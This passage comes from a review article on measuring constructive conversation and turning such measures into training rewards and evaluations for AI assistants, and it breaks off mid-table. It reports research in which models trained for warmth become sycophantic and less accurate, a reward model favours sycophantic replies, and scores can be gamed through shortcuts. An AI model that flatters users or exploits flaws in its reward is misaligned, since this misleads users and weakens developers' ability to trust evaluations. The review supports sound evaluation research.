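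Saltz and colleagues, who all worked at Jigsaw, tested three of the company's classifiers on 460 American news readers. Each reader saw ten comments on a guide to New York restaurants and ten on a political opinion piece, both from *The New York Times*. One group saw comments in the newspaper's order. The other groups saw the ten comments on each article that scored highest for constructiveness, for curiosity or for telling a personal story. Participants "applied randomly" to a group, according to the paper, so it is unclear whether the researchers assigned them at random.

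On the political article, ranking by constructiveness or curiosity improved most ratings. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the newspaper's order.

| Average rating of the political comments | Newspaper's order | Constructiveness | Curiosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new commenter would get hostile replies (1–5) | 4.53 | 4.14* | 4.16* |
| Others would treat me with respect (1–4) | 1.75 | 2.04 | 2.07* |
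| The comments are informative (1–4) | 2.13 | 2.69* | 2.65* |
| The information is trustworthy (1–4) | 1.89 | 2.35* | 2.33* |
| The comments are interesting (1–4) | 2.21 | 2.63* | 2.59* |

Readers who saw the constructive comments also thought the commenters had a better opinion of Republican voters. No ranking changed how favorable the commenters seemed toward Democratic voters, or how likely readers were to look at similar comments again. Ranking by personal stories had no significant effect on any rating of the political comments. On the restaurant guide, the only effect of ranking by personal stories or constructiveness was that the comments seemed more informative. Altogether, 12 of the 42 comparisons with the newspaper's order were significant.

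The finding about respect, which is in the paper's title, is among the weakest. It holds only for the curiosity ranking on the political article, with a p-value of 0.038, just under the usual cutoff of 0.05. When Saltz and colleagues tested whether ranking affected respect across both articles, the p-value was 0.058, although they call this significant. The results for informativeness and trustworthiness are much stronger, with p-values of 0.001 or less.

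A more basic problem is that each ranking produced only one set of ten comments per article. The most curious comments on another article might not have impressed readers. On the restaurant guide, for example, readers found the curious comments less informative than the constructive ones or the personal stories, because they wanted recommendations rather than questions. The constructive comments were also longer than the others, which put some readers off.

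The readers also only guessed how others would treat a new commenter, and nobody posted a comment. The experiment therefore shows that these rankings can make a comment section look better to readers, but it doesn't show whether they improve the discussion.

### Whether good comments get good replies

Naab, Ruess and Küchler (2023), in *The influence of the deliberative quality of user comments*, studied how real discussions continued after a comment. Six trained coders read 1,234 comments and 4,145 replies on the Facebook pages of 14 German news outlets. They marked a text as respectful if it contained no incivility, and as rational if it gave reasons, facts, a source or a personal experience. They marked it as constructive if it stayed on topic, proposed a solution or asked a genuine question. They also noted whether it responded to another commenter. As in other studies, coders agreed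 least about whether a comment gave reasons.

Rational comments got about 60% more replies than otherwise similar comments. Respectful and constructive comments got no more replies than others. Comments that responded to someone else were more likely to get at least one reply.

Replies also tended to share the qualities of the comment above them. Naab and colleagues found that a reply to a constructive comment had 3.62 times the odds of being constructive, which doesn't mean it was 3.62 times as likely. Because odds ratios are easy to misread, the last two columns convert their results into probabilities for a typical thread in which the first comment has none of the other qualities.

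| Quality | Odds ratio | Chance that a reply has it if the first comment doesn't | Chance if the first comment does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respect | 1.70 | 66% | 77% |
| Rationality | 1.51 | 31% | 41% |
| Constructiveness | 3.62 | 12% | 33% |

Each quality in a comment predicted only the same quality in its replies. A respectful comment didn't get more rational replies, for example. Naab and colleagues suggest that people copy the standard they see rather than think harder in response to a good comment, because harder thinking should improve replies in every respect.

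However, the data can't show that good comments cause good replies. People chose what to write and which threads to join, so something else may explain both. A comment about braking distances will attract people who like to argue from figures, and they might have argued the same way if the comment had contained no figures. The statistical model accounts for differences between news posts, but not for differences between the subjects that commenters raise under the same post. Naab and colleagues did rule out one alternative explanation, that the results came from first commenters replying in their own threads. First commenters wrote about a fifth of the replies in those threads, but leaving these out didn't change the results.

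The strongest result may also be partly due to how "constructive" was defined. Staying on topic was by far the most common way for a text to count as constructive, and replies to a comment about the article are likely to be about the article too.

These outcomes are also features of the discussion itself. Under Gillespie and Goddard's rule, a link between one text score and another doesn't count as criterion validity. If coders mistake long-windedness for rationality, long-winded comments that get long-winded replies will look like rational comments that get rational replies.

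### Defining constructiveness by the outcome

One way to avoid this circularity is to start from the outcome. In *An LLM Feature-based Framework for Dialogue Constructiveness Assessment*, Zhou, Farag and Vlachos (2024) treat a conversation as constructive if it ended well, then look across three sets of conversations for features of the text that predict the ending.

| Conversations | Outcome | Most important features |
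|---|---|---|
| 213 disputes between Wikipedia editors | Whether the dispute escalated to a volunteer mediator | Saying "you" (more escalation), better arguments and hedges such as "I think" (less) |
| 1,000 debates about deleting a Wikipedia article | Whether administrators kept or deleted it | Negative sentiment (deleted), neutral sentiment (kept) |
| 542 conversations about veganism, Brexit or Covid-19 vaccination | How far a participant afterwards agreed that people on the other side have good reasons | Better arguments (slightly less agreement), hedges (mixed) |

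Zhou and colleagues used word lists to count some of the features, such as pronouns and polite phrases. GPT-4 labeled others, such as insults and counterarguments, and graded the arguments in each conversation out of 10. The researchers then fitted a simple regression to each set of conversations, so that each feature's contribution was easy to see.

The approach depends on how well the chosen outcomes reflect good conversation, and each of the three is open to question. Editors who ask for a mediator may be handling a hard dispute sensibly. Deleting a bad article is the right result of a good debate, so "kept" isn't better than "deleted". Negative sentiment in these debates may often just be the opinion that the article is bad, in which case it predicts deletion but doesn't measure how well people talked. The third outcome is the participant's rating after the conversation, not the change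 from before it, so someone who already respected the other side would count as a success even if the conversation had no effect.

The results for argument quality are especially hard to reconcile with a single score for constructiveness. On Wikipedia, disputes with better arguments escalated less. In the conversations about veganism, Brexit and vaccination, argument quality was the most important feature in the regression, but higher grades went with slightly less openness to the other side. When the grade was the only feature used there, the correlation between predicted and actual ratings was just 0.01.

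Zhou and colleagues suggest an explanation for the negative effect. Conversations got low grades for argument when participants mostly asked questions, and often got high grades when participants argued back. People who ask questions may learn more about the other side, or they may have been more open to begin with. Arguing well for one's own view is not a sign of either. When Zhou and colleagues read conversations with high grades, they found that participants ended up more open if the other speaker had also argued convincingly. They warn that the negative effect is close to zero and should be interpreted cautiously.

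The Wikipedia result, too, may reflect civility as well as reasoning. Disputes with better-graded arguments tended to contain fewer personal attacks (a correlation of −0.53) and more politeness (0.43). Editors who argue well may also be more civil, or GPT-4 may have given lower grades to arguments that came with insults.

The details of a measure can change what it predicts. Zhou and colleagues counted hedges with two overlapping word lists. In the conversations on controversial topics, hedges from one list predicted less openness, while hedges from the other predicted more.

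### Predicting the outcome for the wrong reason

A model can also predict an outcome without measuring anything about how people talked. Suppose most people think vegans have good reasons, but few think the same of people who refuse vaccines. A model that only recognizes the topic will predict openness better than chance, even if it can't tell a good conversation from a bad one. Researchers call such a rule a shortcut because it works on the test data but not in general.

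Zhou and colleagues tested for this by checking the predictions within each topic, where recognizing the topic no longer helps. The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual ratings.

| Model | All topics together | Brexit | Vaccination | Veganism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on word embeddings, which represent words as numbers | 0.39 | −0.04 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Longformer, a neural network for long texts | 0.37 | 0.01 | 0.06 | −0.01 |
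| GPT-4o, without examples | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Regression on the listed features | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.35 |

When all topics were combined, the first two models did about as well as the regression on listed features, but within a single topic they performed close to chance. Zhou and colleagues found that both models mostly predicted each topic's average rating. GPT-4o was given no examples from these data, but its accuracy still varied greatly between topics.

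The regression on listed features passed this test, but the test covers only one kind of shortcut in one set of conversations. In the deletion debates, sentiment could be another shortcut, since it may reveal how people voted. A correlation between a score and an outcome is therefore weak evidence until someone has checked it within topics and ruled out other shortcuts. The same check would matter to a developer who wants to use predicted outcomes as rewards.

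### Changing minds about people who disagree

Some of those conversations come from an experiment on whether talking makes people more open to the other side. Farag, Brand and colleagues (2022), in *Opening up Minds with Argumentative Dialogues*, collected 183 conversations about veganism, Brexit and Covid-19 vaccination. Participants thought they were chatting with a computer program, but one of five postgraduate students was writing the replies. The students could draw on a database of arguments from a debate website. They were meant to help participants understand the other side, not to persuade them.

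Before and after the chat, participants rated on a seven-point scale whether people on the other side had good reasons, whether they were unintelligent, irrational or ignorant, and whether they were unethical, immoral or of bad character. Fifty other people answered the same questions before and after chatting about holidays and weekends with a program.

| Average improvement in the rating of opponents | Conversation about the issue | Chat about holidays and weekends |
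|---|---|---|
| Reasons | 0.35 | 0.08 |
| Intellect | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Morality | 0.13 | 0.12 |

Only the difference for reasons was statistically significant. Even for reasons, about half of the participants didn't change their rating, 36% became more open and 12% became less open. Farag and colleagues point out that participants started with a better opinion of their opponents' morality than of their reasons, so the morality ratings had less room to improve. Hearing good arguments for a view may also improve only people's opinion of the arguments.

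The comparison has weaknesses. Only 120 of the 183 conversations could be used, because participants in the rest didn't answer the questions afterwards. If annoyed participants were more likely to skip them, the true gain is smaller than the measured one. The comparison group also talked to a fairly poor chatbot, while the others talked to a person, so part of the difference may come from having a more pleasant partner. Nobody checked whether the gain lasted.

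Participants also rated the chat itself, and these ratings barely correlated with the change in openness. The correlation was 0.01 for how enjoyable the chat was and 0.16 for how persuasive it was. The strongest correlation was −0.19, for how overcomplicated it was. Features of the student's writing, such as the share of questions and the use of polite phrases, were no more strongly correlated with the change. Farag and colleagues also tried two chatbots of the time. Participants found one much clearer and less frustrating, so a developer relying on their ratings would have preferred it, but the two had almost the same effect on openness.

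### Satisfaction, quality and lasting change

A larger and more recent experiment found the same disconnect with a modern chatbot. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) had 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans discuss a political issue of their choice with GPT-4.1. The chatbot posed as a supporter of the participant's own party or of the other one, and either agreed or disagreed with the participant. The researchers measured participants' satisfaction and scored their messages on a discussion quality index. Messages score higher on this index if they respond to the chatbot and elaborate on the participant's points, among other things. The researchers also measured affective polarization, which is how much warmer people feel toward their own party than toward the other, with each rated from 0 to 100.

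The table compares three versions of the chatbot with one that belonged to the participant's party and agreed.

| Chatbot | Satisfaction | Affective polarization | Discussion quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own party, disagrees | −0.80 | −3.1 | No clear difference |
| Other party, agrees | −0.28 | −5.3 | Slightly higher |
| Other party, disagrees | −0.71 | −3.0 | Highest |

Participants were most satisfied with the chatbot that shared both their party and their opinion, but it reduced polarization the least. Discussion quality was highest with a chatbot from the opposing party that disagreed with them, while polarization fell most with one from the opposing party that agreed. Which chatbot had the "better conversation" therefore depends on which of these three measures one might use. These results compare versions of the chatbot, so they don't show whether people who had better discussions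 changed more than others who talked to the same version.

Less polarization isn't always an obvious improvement either. Participants became less polarized when a chatbot from their own party disagreed with them, but mainly because they liked their own party less rather than the other party more.

Kim and colleagues surveyed 1,627 of the participants again at least four weeks later. The effects had disappeared, except that people whose own side had disagreed with them still saw a larger gap between their views and their party's. A score that predicts attitudes right after a conversation may therefore predict little about them a month later.

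In *Taming toxic talk*, Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) measured people's behavior rather than their self-reports. Working with the moderators of seven Reddit communities, they invited users who had just had a toxic comment removed to talk to a chatbot about their online behavior. The 893 who agreed included a control group that got no chat. The experiment ran in 2023 and 2024 with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The first chatbots asked about the removed comment, and later ones asked more general questions.

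The later conversations were better. The share in which users reflected on their own behavior rose from 12% to 34%, and the share containing hostility fell from 29% to 11%. Part of the improvement may be due to who took part, since the later invitation was worded differently and fewer people accepted it. Some users thanked the chatbot or promised to do better. Yet none of the chatbots significantly changed how toxic users were over the following month, as measured by Perspective scores or by comment removals by moderators. Foote and colleagues found that users who had been more hostile beforehand were less likely to have a good conversation, so the chatbots may have worked best on people who had little to change. The conversations were also short, with a median of three messages from each side, and longer ones might have had more effect.

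### The evidence for each construct

For each construct, the table lists the measure with the best combination of reliability and evidence on outcomes. Some constructs have a more reliable measure, such as the DQI's category for respect toward demands, but there is no evidence that it predicts anything. The reliability figures use different statistics, so they aren't directly comparable.

| Construct | Best measure so far | Reliability | Evidence on outcomes | Main gap |
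|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Trained coders mark whether a comment gives reasons, facts, a source or an experience | 0.55 for giving reasons (Gwet's AC1, another statistic corrected for chance) | More replies, and more rational ones, in Naab and colleagues' data (correlational) | Doesn't measure whether the reasons are good, and graded argument quality predicted different things in different settings |
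| Civility | Trained coders mark whether a comment is uncivil | Alpha of 0.67 in Stolwijk and colleagues' study | More respectful replies in Naab and colleagues' data (correlational) | Politely worded intolerance can pass, and little evidence concerns outcomes outside the text |
| Curiosity | Trained annotators mark attempts to clarify or understand, as in Schmer-Galunder and colleagues' study | Alpha of 0.625 | None for these labels, though ranking by a similar classifier improved readers' impressions of one political comment section | Nobody has shown that people with high scores want to learn or do learn |
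| Acknowledgment | The conversational receptiveness model | Raters put two replies in the same order 60.6% of the time, where guessing gives 50% | Fewer later attacks on Wikipedia (correlational), and better impressions of the writer in experiments | Doesn't check whether the writer understood the other person |

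## Applying the measures to AI assistants

Researchers developed nearly all of these measures on conversations between people who talk as equals. In a deliberation, each participant has interests, can change their mind and owes the others reasons. An AI assistant usually has no stake in the issue, works on the user's request instead of making requests of its own, and talks to a vast number of people. The same words can therefore deserve a different score when an assistant writes them.

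Some good conduct requires no sacrifice from an assistant, because it has no stake in the outcome. A resident who wants a speed limit of 20 on Mill Road but offers to accept it during school hours only is giving something up, and the offer earns the DQI's top code for constructive politics. An assistant that suggests the same compromise gives up nothing. Its suggestion may be useful, but the code is no longer evidence of a willingness to compromise. Often the DQI wouldn't apply at all, because an assistant explaining how speed limits work makes no demand.

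Serving the user also changes what counts as a good contribution. If the resident asks for a letter to the council arguing for the lower limit, the assistant should probably write a one-sided letter, even though coders would give it a 0 for constructive politics. Citizens also owe each other a hearing, but the obligations between a user and an assistant aren't mutual, because the user can ignore the assistant's question or close the window without wronging anyone.

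Finally, a citizen who argues for one side in a comment section will usually hear from the other side, but someone who asks an assistant about a policy may hear only the assistant. The same may be true of everyone else who asks it, so a slight lean in its replies could matter more than one commenter's strong opinion. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) argues that a model fails to respect users' independence if it makes a more persuasive case for one side. Anthropic trains Claude to avoid giving its own opinion on subjects such as abortion and gun control. By that standard, openly defending a view is a fault in an assistant, even though citizens contribute to a debate that way.

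### The reply, the user's answer and later conversations

A developer can score the assistant's reply, the user's next message, or later conversations between people. Suppose a supporter of a lower speed limit on their road asks an assistant why a neighbour opposes it. A rater could check whether the reply states the neighbour's argument correctly, or whether the user's next message treats that argument fairly. A researcher could also observe how the two neighbours later discuss the limit.

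The assistant's reply is the easiest part of the conversation to score. The user's next message shows more about the assistant's effect, but it also depends on how hostile the user was beforehand, as in the Reddit experiment on toxic commenters. Comparing two assistants by their users' messages is therefore misleading unless users are randomly assigned to them.

The conversations people have with each other after talking to an assistant are the hardest to observe, but the older measures suit them best. The speakers have something at stake and are expected to give each other reasons, so a Discourse Quality Index (DQI) score measures roughly what Steenbergen and colleagues intended.

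### A chatbot before a group discussion

*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, an October 2026 experiment by researchers at Google DeepMind and MIT, scored such conversations. 391 groups of three Americans each spent ten minutes discussing one of three policies by text: ending federal funding for public broadcasters, adding a work requirement to Medicaid (public health insurance for people with low incomes), or letting police use live facial recognition in public.

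Before the discussion, the researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three seven-minute activities. Some talked to a chatbot about their view of the policy, some answered similar questions in writing by themselves, and some watched an unrelated video. Everyone in a group had done the same activity.

The researchers told the chatbot to help users explain their view, separate what they knew from what they assumed, and consider how an opponent might reason. It had to stay neutral, keep its replies to two or three sentences, and avoid praising users' views or paraphrasing everything they said.

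A language model then scored the group discussions with an adapted DQI. This version replaced the participation category with engagement, which is whether a message responds to other participants. The model added up the seven codes for each relevant message, and the researchers averaged the totals for each group. The table shows the differences in DQI points, and asterisks mark the statistically significant ones.

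| Comparison | All groups | Groups with supporters and opponents | One-sided groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot and video | 0.23* | 0.27* | 0.03 |
| Chatbot and writing | 0.19* | 0.22* | 0.05 |
| Writing and video | 0.03 | 0.05 | −0.02 |

The gain over the video was 0.31 standard deviations. About 62% of the chatbot groups scored above the median video group, compared with the 50% expected if there were no effect. Writing alone made no detectable difference, so time to think probably doesn't explain the gain by itself. The gain seems to come from groups that disagreed, but with only 88 one-sided groups, the estimate for them is too uncertain to rule out an equally large gain.

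Three categories account for 0.19 of the 0.23 points: respect toward counterarguments (0.08), level of justification (0.06) and constructive politics (0.05). None of these differences was significant by itself. Engagement didn't change, so there is no sign that the chatbot made people respond to each other more often.

This result is less certain because the same model, Google's Gemma 4 31B, served as both chatbot and judge. It may have scored messages higher when their writers had picked up its way of reasoning. Another Google model gave the groups similar scores (a correlation of 0.88), but it may have the same bias. The researchers also compared Gemma's scores with human ratings of 89 messages. The correlation was 0.70 for the total and 0.74 for justification, but only 0.49 for respect toward counterarguments, the category that contributed most to the gain.

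Before the discussion, people who had talked to the chatbot also reported understanding their opponents' reasons slightly better than people in the other two conditions did. Afterwards the difference was no longer significant, perhaps because everyone had heard from other people by then.

The chatbot's instructions discouraged phrases such as "that makes sense" and "that's a great point". The conversational receptiveness model gives higher scores to similar phrases, so a developer who chose between chatbots by that score might have rejected this one, even though it led to better discussions. The results do not show that an ordinary assistant would have the same effect, because the researchers designed their chatbot to ask and reflect, while commercial assistants mainly answer questions.

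### Developers' tests of political bias

Developers' published evaluations cover these constructs mainly in relation to politics. The companies have commercial reasons to test for bias. Fortune (2025) reported that they had to deal with the Trump administration's new procurement rules and that complaints of bias could become a business risk.

Anthropic's test, from November 2025, uses pairs of prompts that make the same request from opposing political sides, such as an essay for and an essay against a policy. It has 1,350 pairs on 150 topics. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the replies on three criteria:

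- Even-handedness is whether both replies are helpful and similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence.
- Opposing perspectives is whether a reply acknowledges the other side through qualifications, caveats or counterarguments.
- Refusals are replies in which the model declines to help.

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% on even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. But only 46% of Opus 4.1's replies and 35% of Sonnet 4.5's acknowledged opposing perspectives. A model can pass the even-handedness test by writing two equally one-sided essays, though a user normally sees only one of them.

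When GPT-5 graded the same replies, it agreed with Sonnet 4.5 on even-handedness 92% of the time. As with rare incivility, this figure should be corrected for chance. If both graders passed about 90% of the pairs, which is close to the average for the six models, they would agree on 82% by chance, and kappa would be about 0.56. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the graders sometimes disagreed because GPT-5 passed a pair in which one reply sounded helpful and neutral but didn't engage with the request.

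OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), from a month earlier, presents a test with about 500 questions. It covers 100 topics with five questions on each, ranging from an emotionally charged liberal question to an equally charged conservative one. GPT-5 graded the replies for five kinds of bias: dismissing the user's viewpoint, amplifying the user's political stance, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side selectively, and refusing without a valid reason.

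The grader combined these into a score from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. OpenAI gives worst-case scores of 0.138 for its older model o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and found about 30% less bias in GPT-5. Bias was greatest on charged questions, especially liberal ones. OpenAI also estimated that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT replies showed signs of political bias. Most ChatGPT replies had nothing to do with politics, so this figure is weak evidence of how often political replies are biased.

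The two tests cover the four constructs unevenly.

| Construct | Anthropic's test | OpenAI's test |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Compares the depth and evidence given to each side, so two equally weak arguments can pass | Penalizes leaving out legitimate perspectives |
| Civility | No separate criterion | Penalizes dismissing the user's view and amplifying their stance in charged language |
| Curiosity | None | None |
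| Acknowledgment | Gives credit for mentioning the other side's arguments | Penalizes dismissing the user's view, but gives no credit for understanding it |

Anthropic's guidelines for Claude say that it should be able to describe each side's views in terms that side would recognize and support, which is a demanding form of restating. None of the three criteria in Anthropic's test measures this directly. A developer could do so by showing supporters of a policy the model's summary of their case and asking whether it is accurate.

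Anthropic still routinely tests its models for political even-handedness. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, includes this among the tests of bias and integrity. According to *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), an article on the machine-run news site The Stochastic Parrot, Anthropic reported in October that Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 had each scored 99%. The site ran its own 36 pairs of mirrored prompts on Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, and a judge from outside Anthropic passed 34 to 36 of them. With so few pairs, even a perfect result is compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 10%. If Anthropic's models do score 99%, the test can show little further improvement.

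### From a score to a reward

In training, the usual objective is the expected reward minus a penalty for drifting from the original model:

J(π) = E[*r*(*x*, *y*)] − β × E[log(π(*y*|*x*) / π₀(*y*|*x*))]

Here *x* is a prompt, *y* is the model's reply and *r*(*x*, *y*) is the reward for that reply. E means the average over many prompts and replies. The probability that the model in training gives reply *y* to prompt *x* is π(*y*|*x*), and π₀(*y*|*x*) is the same probability for the original model. The second average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if training has not changed these probabilities and grows as the two models' probabilities become more different. The number β sets the strength of the penalty for this difference.

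The penalty helps the model keep its other abilities and limits how far it can exploit errors in the reward. The model that maximizes the objective multiplies each reply's original probability by exp(*r*/β), then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose a model has only two possible replies, which start out equally likely and have constructiveness scores of 0.9 and 0.4. The better-scoring reply ends up with a probability of 73% if β is 0.5, and more than 99% if β is 0.1. With a weak penalty, the model therefore strongly favors the better-scoring reply even when the difference in score is small and uncertain.

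The reward can come from human preferences. People choose the better of two replies, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices, usually with a version of the Bradley–Terry formula. Nobody has to define constructiveness, but the reward model also rewards anything else people like, such as length or flattery.

With a rubric, the developer decides how to combine the LLM judge's scores. This makes the priorities visible and easy to change, provided the judge measures what the criteria describe.

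Outcomes are closest to the purpose of constructive conversation, but they are slow to collect and noisy. In the self-reflection experiment, sessions took about half an hour on average, and each group of three people produced one score. The researchers needed hundreds of groups to detect a difference between a chatbot and a video. A training run may need rewards for 100,000 replies, so a developer would probably have to train a model to predict outcomes, and such a model can learn shortcuts like the ones Zhou and colleagues found.

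### Reddit votes as a reward

Reddit votes are available in bulk and record how readers reacted, although they reflect preferences as much as outcomes. In *KARMA*, Scott and Roberts (2026) trained a reward model on about 400,000 comments from 14,000 communities. They labelled a comment as rewarding if its vote score was at least 40% of the score of the comment or post it replied to. The model predicted this label from the text of the conversation with 71% accuracy.

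They then trained six small language models on this reward with a β of 0.5. In one version of the training, the models replied to ordinary chatbot prompts, and in the other they replied to Reddit conversations. Scott and Roberts wanted the models to get better at "reading the room", and tested this partly with a humour recognition benchmark. Every model's score rose, but none exceeded 0.535. Half of the texts in the original humour dataset are jokes, so guessing would score about 0.5.

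The version with ordinary prompts lowered toxicity in five of the six models, while the version with Reddit conversations raised it in three and lowered it in three. The training data can therefore matter as much as the reward. Sycophancy also tended to fall with ordinary prompts, but not significantly.

Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions, fell in all six models trained on ordinary prompts. Because these models were never trained on Reddit text, Scott and Roberts conclude that votes reward something at odds with accuracy. They also say that factuality fell in every condition, but in their own results three of the models scored higher on TruthfulQA after training on Reddit conversations.

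A second reward model was also given each comment's community and posting time. It predicted votes better (an AUC of 0.77 instead of 0.75), but training with it worked less well for one of the two models tested. That model became more toxic and more sycophantic than it was before training. Results for the other model were mixed. Knowing that a joke appeared in a popular forum at a busy hour helps predict its votes but doesn't help anyone write a better reply. So a reward model's accuracy, which is the easiest thing for developers to check, doesn't guarantee good training results.

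KARMA combines everything that earns votes into one number, so it can't show whether a model's score rose because its replies became funnier, more relevant or more polite. Votes also may not reflect constructiveness, as the Yahoo threads showed.

### A rubric with adjustable weights

In *From Constitutions to Control* (September 2026), Gaebler, Isley and colleagues took the opposite approach and split the reward into many parts. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to help turn Anthropic's published constitution for Claude, a long description of how the model should behave, into 329 separately scored items. They wanted each item to describe a single behavior and a higher score always to mean more of it, so overly harsh feedback and overly soft feedback are separate items rather than opposite ends of one scale.

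Some items can't be scored from the reply alone. If an assistant agrees with a user that a poem is good, the agreement may be flattery or the assistant's own assessment. The judge therefore compares the reply with new replies to the same prompt with the user's opinion removed. If the assessment changes, the opinion probably influenced the original reply.

In their experiments, Gaebler and colleagues used 89 of the items with three open models of 12 to 20 billion parameters. Each model scored candidate replies on the items and ranked the replies using the constitution. A regression then found the item weights that best reproduced the rankings. The researchers adjusted selected weights, picked the highest-scoring candidate for each prompt, and trained the model to imitate those replies. This is simpler than maximizing the objective above, because the model only imitates existing replies. It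 is an open question how the rubric would hold up under stronger optimization.

The fitted weights showed that Gemma 3's rankings favoured sycophantic replies, even though the constitution discourages sycophancy. This would have been hard to see with an ordinary reward model. Here the researchers could correct it by making the weight negative. After training with a strong enough penalty, all three models' ratings of a text depended less on whether the user claimed to like or dislike it. The effect extended to arguments, although training had covered only poems and mathematical solutions.

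The same method could give separate weights to reasoning, civility, curiosity and acknowledgment, but Gaebler and colleagues didn't test this. They varied the weights for political lean, helpfulness and sycophancy. Scott and Roberts didn't isolate any of the four constructs either.

### Raising acknowledgment without training

Anthropic's character training comes closer to rewarding these qualities directly. It uses reinforcement learning to favour replies that fit written traits, including one about acknowledging traditional values alongside progressive ones. But the company gives no figures for the effect of any single trait. The nearest example for curiosity is the method by Zhang, Knox and Choi, which rewards clarifying questions when they improve the final answer.

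In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) tried to make assistants more receptive without changing their parameters. They used Reddit posts in which people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. To measure receptiveness, they had GPT-5.6 Luna score features such as hedging and acknowledgment, then weighted those features to fit the human ratings Yeomans and colleagues had collected. The new scores correlated with those ratings at 0.48, compared with 0.34 for the existing software.

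To check whether the assistant became more lenient toward the user, they also compared its verdict on the user's own account with its verdict on a neutral, third-person account of the same quarrel. A score of 0.5 means the user's perspective made no difference on balance, and a higher score means the assistant blamed the user less when the user told the story.

| Model | Original leniency | When told to be more receptive | When rewriting a finished answer |
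|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.50 |

Telling the models to be more receptive also made them side with the user more often. It worked better to have them answer first and then use a tool to rewrite the answer more receptively without changing its judgment. This raised receptiveness by 1.4 standard deviations for Claude and 2.1 for Gemini, relative to the spread of human comments, and barely changed leniency.

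A developer could try to train a model on such rewrites, but the result might not carry over to the model. Isley and colleagues cite work by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), who found that training models to be warmer can make them more likely to affirm users' false beliefs. The rewriting method preserves the verdict by settling it before the tone changes, while a model trained on the finished replies would have to produce the verdict and the tone together.

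## Where constructiveness conflicts with helpfulness

A reply that scores well for receptiveness can still misjudge the user's quarrel, making it more constructive by one measure but less helpful. Helpfulness is how well a reply serves what the user needs, which may differ from what the user would like to hear. Someone proud of a business plan may want praise but need to know that the plan loses money on every sale, so criticism would be helpful even though it would disappoint them. Even a well-written reply serves the user badly if it gives three paragraphs about the timetable when they asked for a train time.

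### How each construct can get in the way

Rewarding reasoning lengthens answers to people who only wanted a fact. A cook who asks how many grams are in an ounce needs only "about 28". But someone who asks whether they can take ibuprofen with their blood pressure tablets benefits from knowing the reason for the answer. "Check with a pharmacist first, because ibuprofen can raise blood pressure" also gives them a reason to be careful with similar painkillers. Developers can't easily learn the right length by asking users about their priorities. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), length was the feature most strongly associated with people's ratings of replies, but the survey of their priorities didn't include it.

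Civility can soften a warning until the user misses it. Someone who plans to clean a drain with bleach and vinegar needs to hear "Don't mix them, they release chlorine gas." "What a resourceful idea! You might perhaps want to think about ventilation" is polite but doesn't tell them this. The receptiveness model would still penalize "don't" as a negation and reward "perhaps" as a hedge. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) cites research that people are more likely to take advice when it is polite, but a warning can be both polite and clear, as in "Please don't mix them."

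Showing curiosity by asking clarifying questions delays the answer. The delay is worthwhile when the answer depends on something the user hasn't said, but not when the user has an emergency or the question is idle. A developer can remove most of the delay. The health assistant in *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) shows its current answer in one column and its clarifying questions in another, so users can read the answer before deciding whether to refine it.

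Acknowledging a false claim can give it credit. Of the four acts described earlier, registering or restating a claim leaves its truth open, but granting it merit or agreeing with it does not. Measures of constructiveness therefore conflict with helpfulness when they reward all four acts equally. Acknowledgment is part of being helpful when a correction has to address the worry behind a false belief. *A field test of empathetic refutational and motivational interviewing* describes a four-step method, the "empathetic refutational interview", that doctors can learn to use with vaccine-hesitant patients. The doctor asks about the patient's concerns, shows understanding of them without endorsing misinformation, explains why the misconception is wrong, and then gives the facts about vaccination.

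### Does training for warmth make models less accurate?

The best-known experiment on this conflict concerns warmth, which overlaps with civility and acknowledgment. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's replies to sound warmer without changing their content. They then trained five models, from Llama-8b to GPT-4o, to imitate the warm replies.

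The warm models made more errors on all four tests. On average, error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. These averages are well below the "+10 to +30 percentage points" given in the abstract. The gap in error rates between the warm and original models widened when the user sounded sad or stated a false belief.

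| User's message | Extra errors by the warm models |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 points |
| With an expression of sadness | 11.9 points |
| With a false belief | 11 points |
| With a false belief and an expression of emotion | 12.1 points |

Training on any new data can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on cold, concise versions of the same replies. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. The warm replies were shorter, and shorter replies contained slightly more errors, but length explained little of warmth's effect on error rates, which was still 7.0 points after adjusting for length.

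Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute the explanation. They trained three models of about eight billion parameters each on 15,870 conversations from the same source, once with the original replies and once with warm rewrites. The table shows their results on the three tests of factual knowledge that both studies used, averaged over the three models.

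| Test | Change in accuracy after training on the original replies | Change after training on warm rewrites |
|---|---|---|
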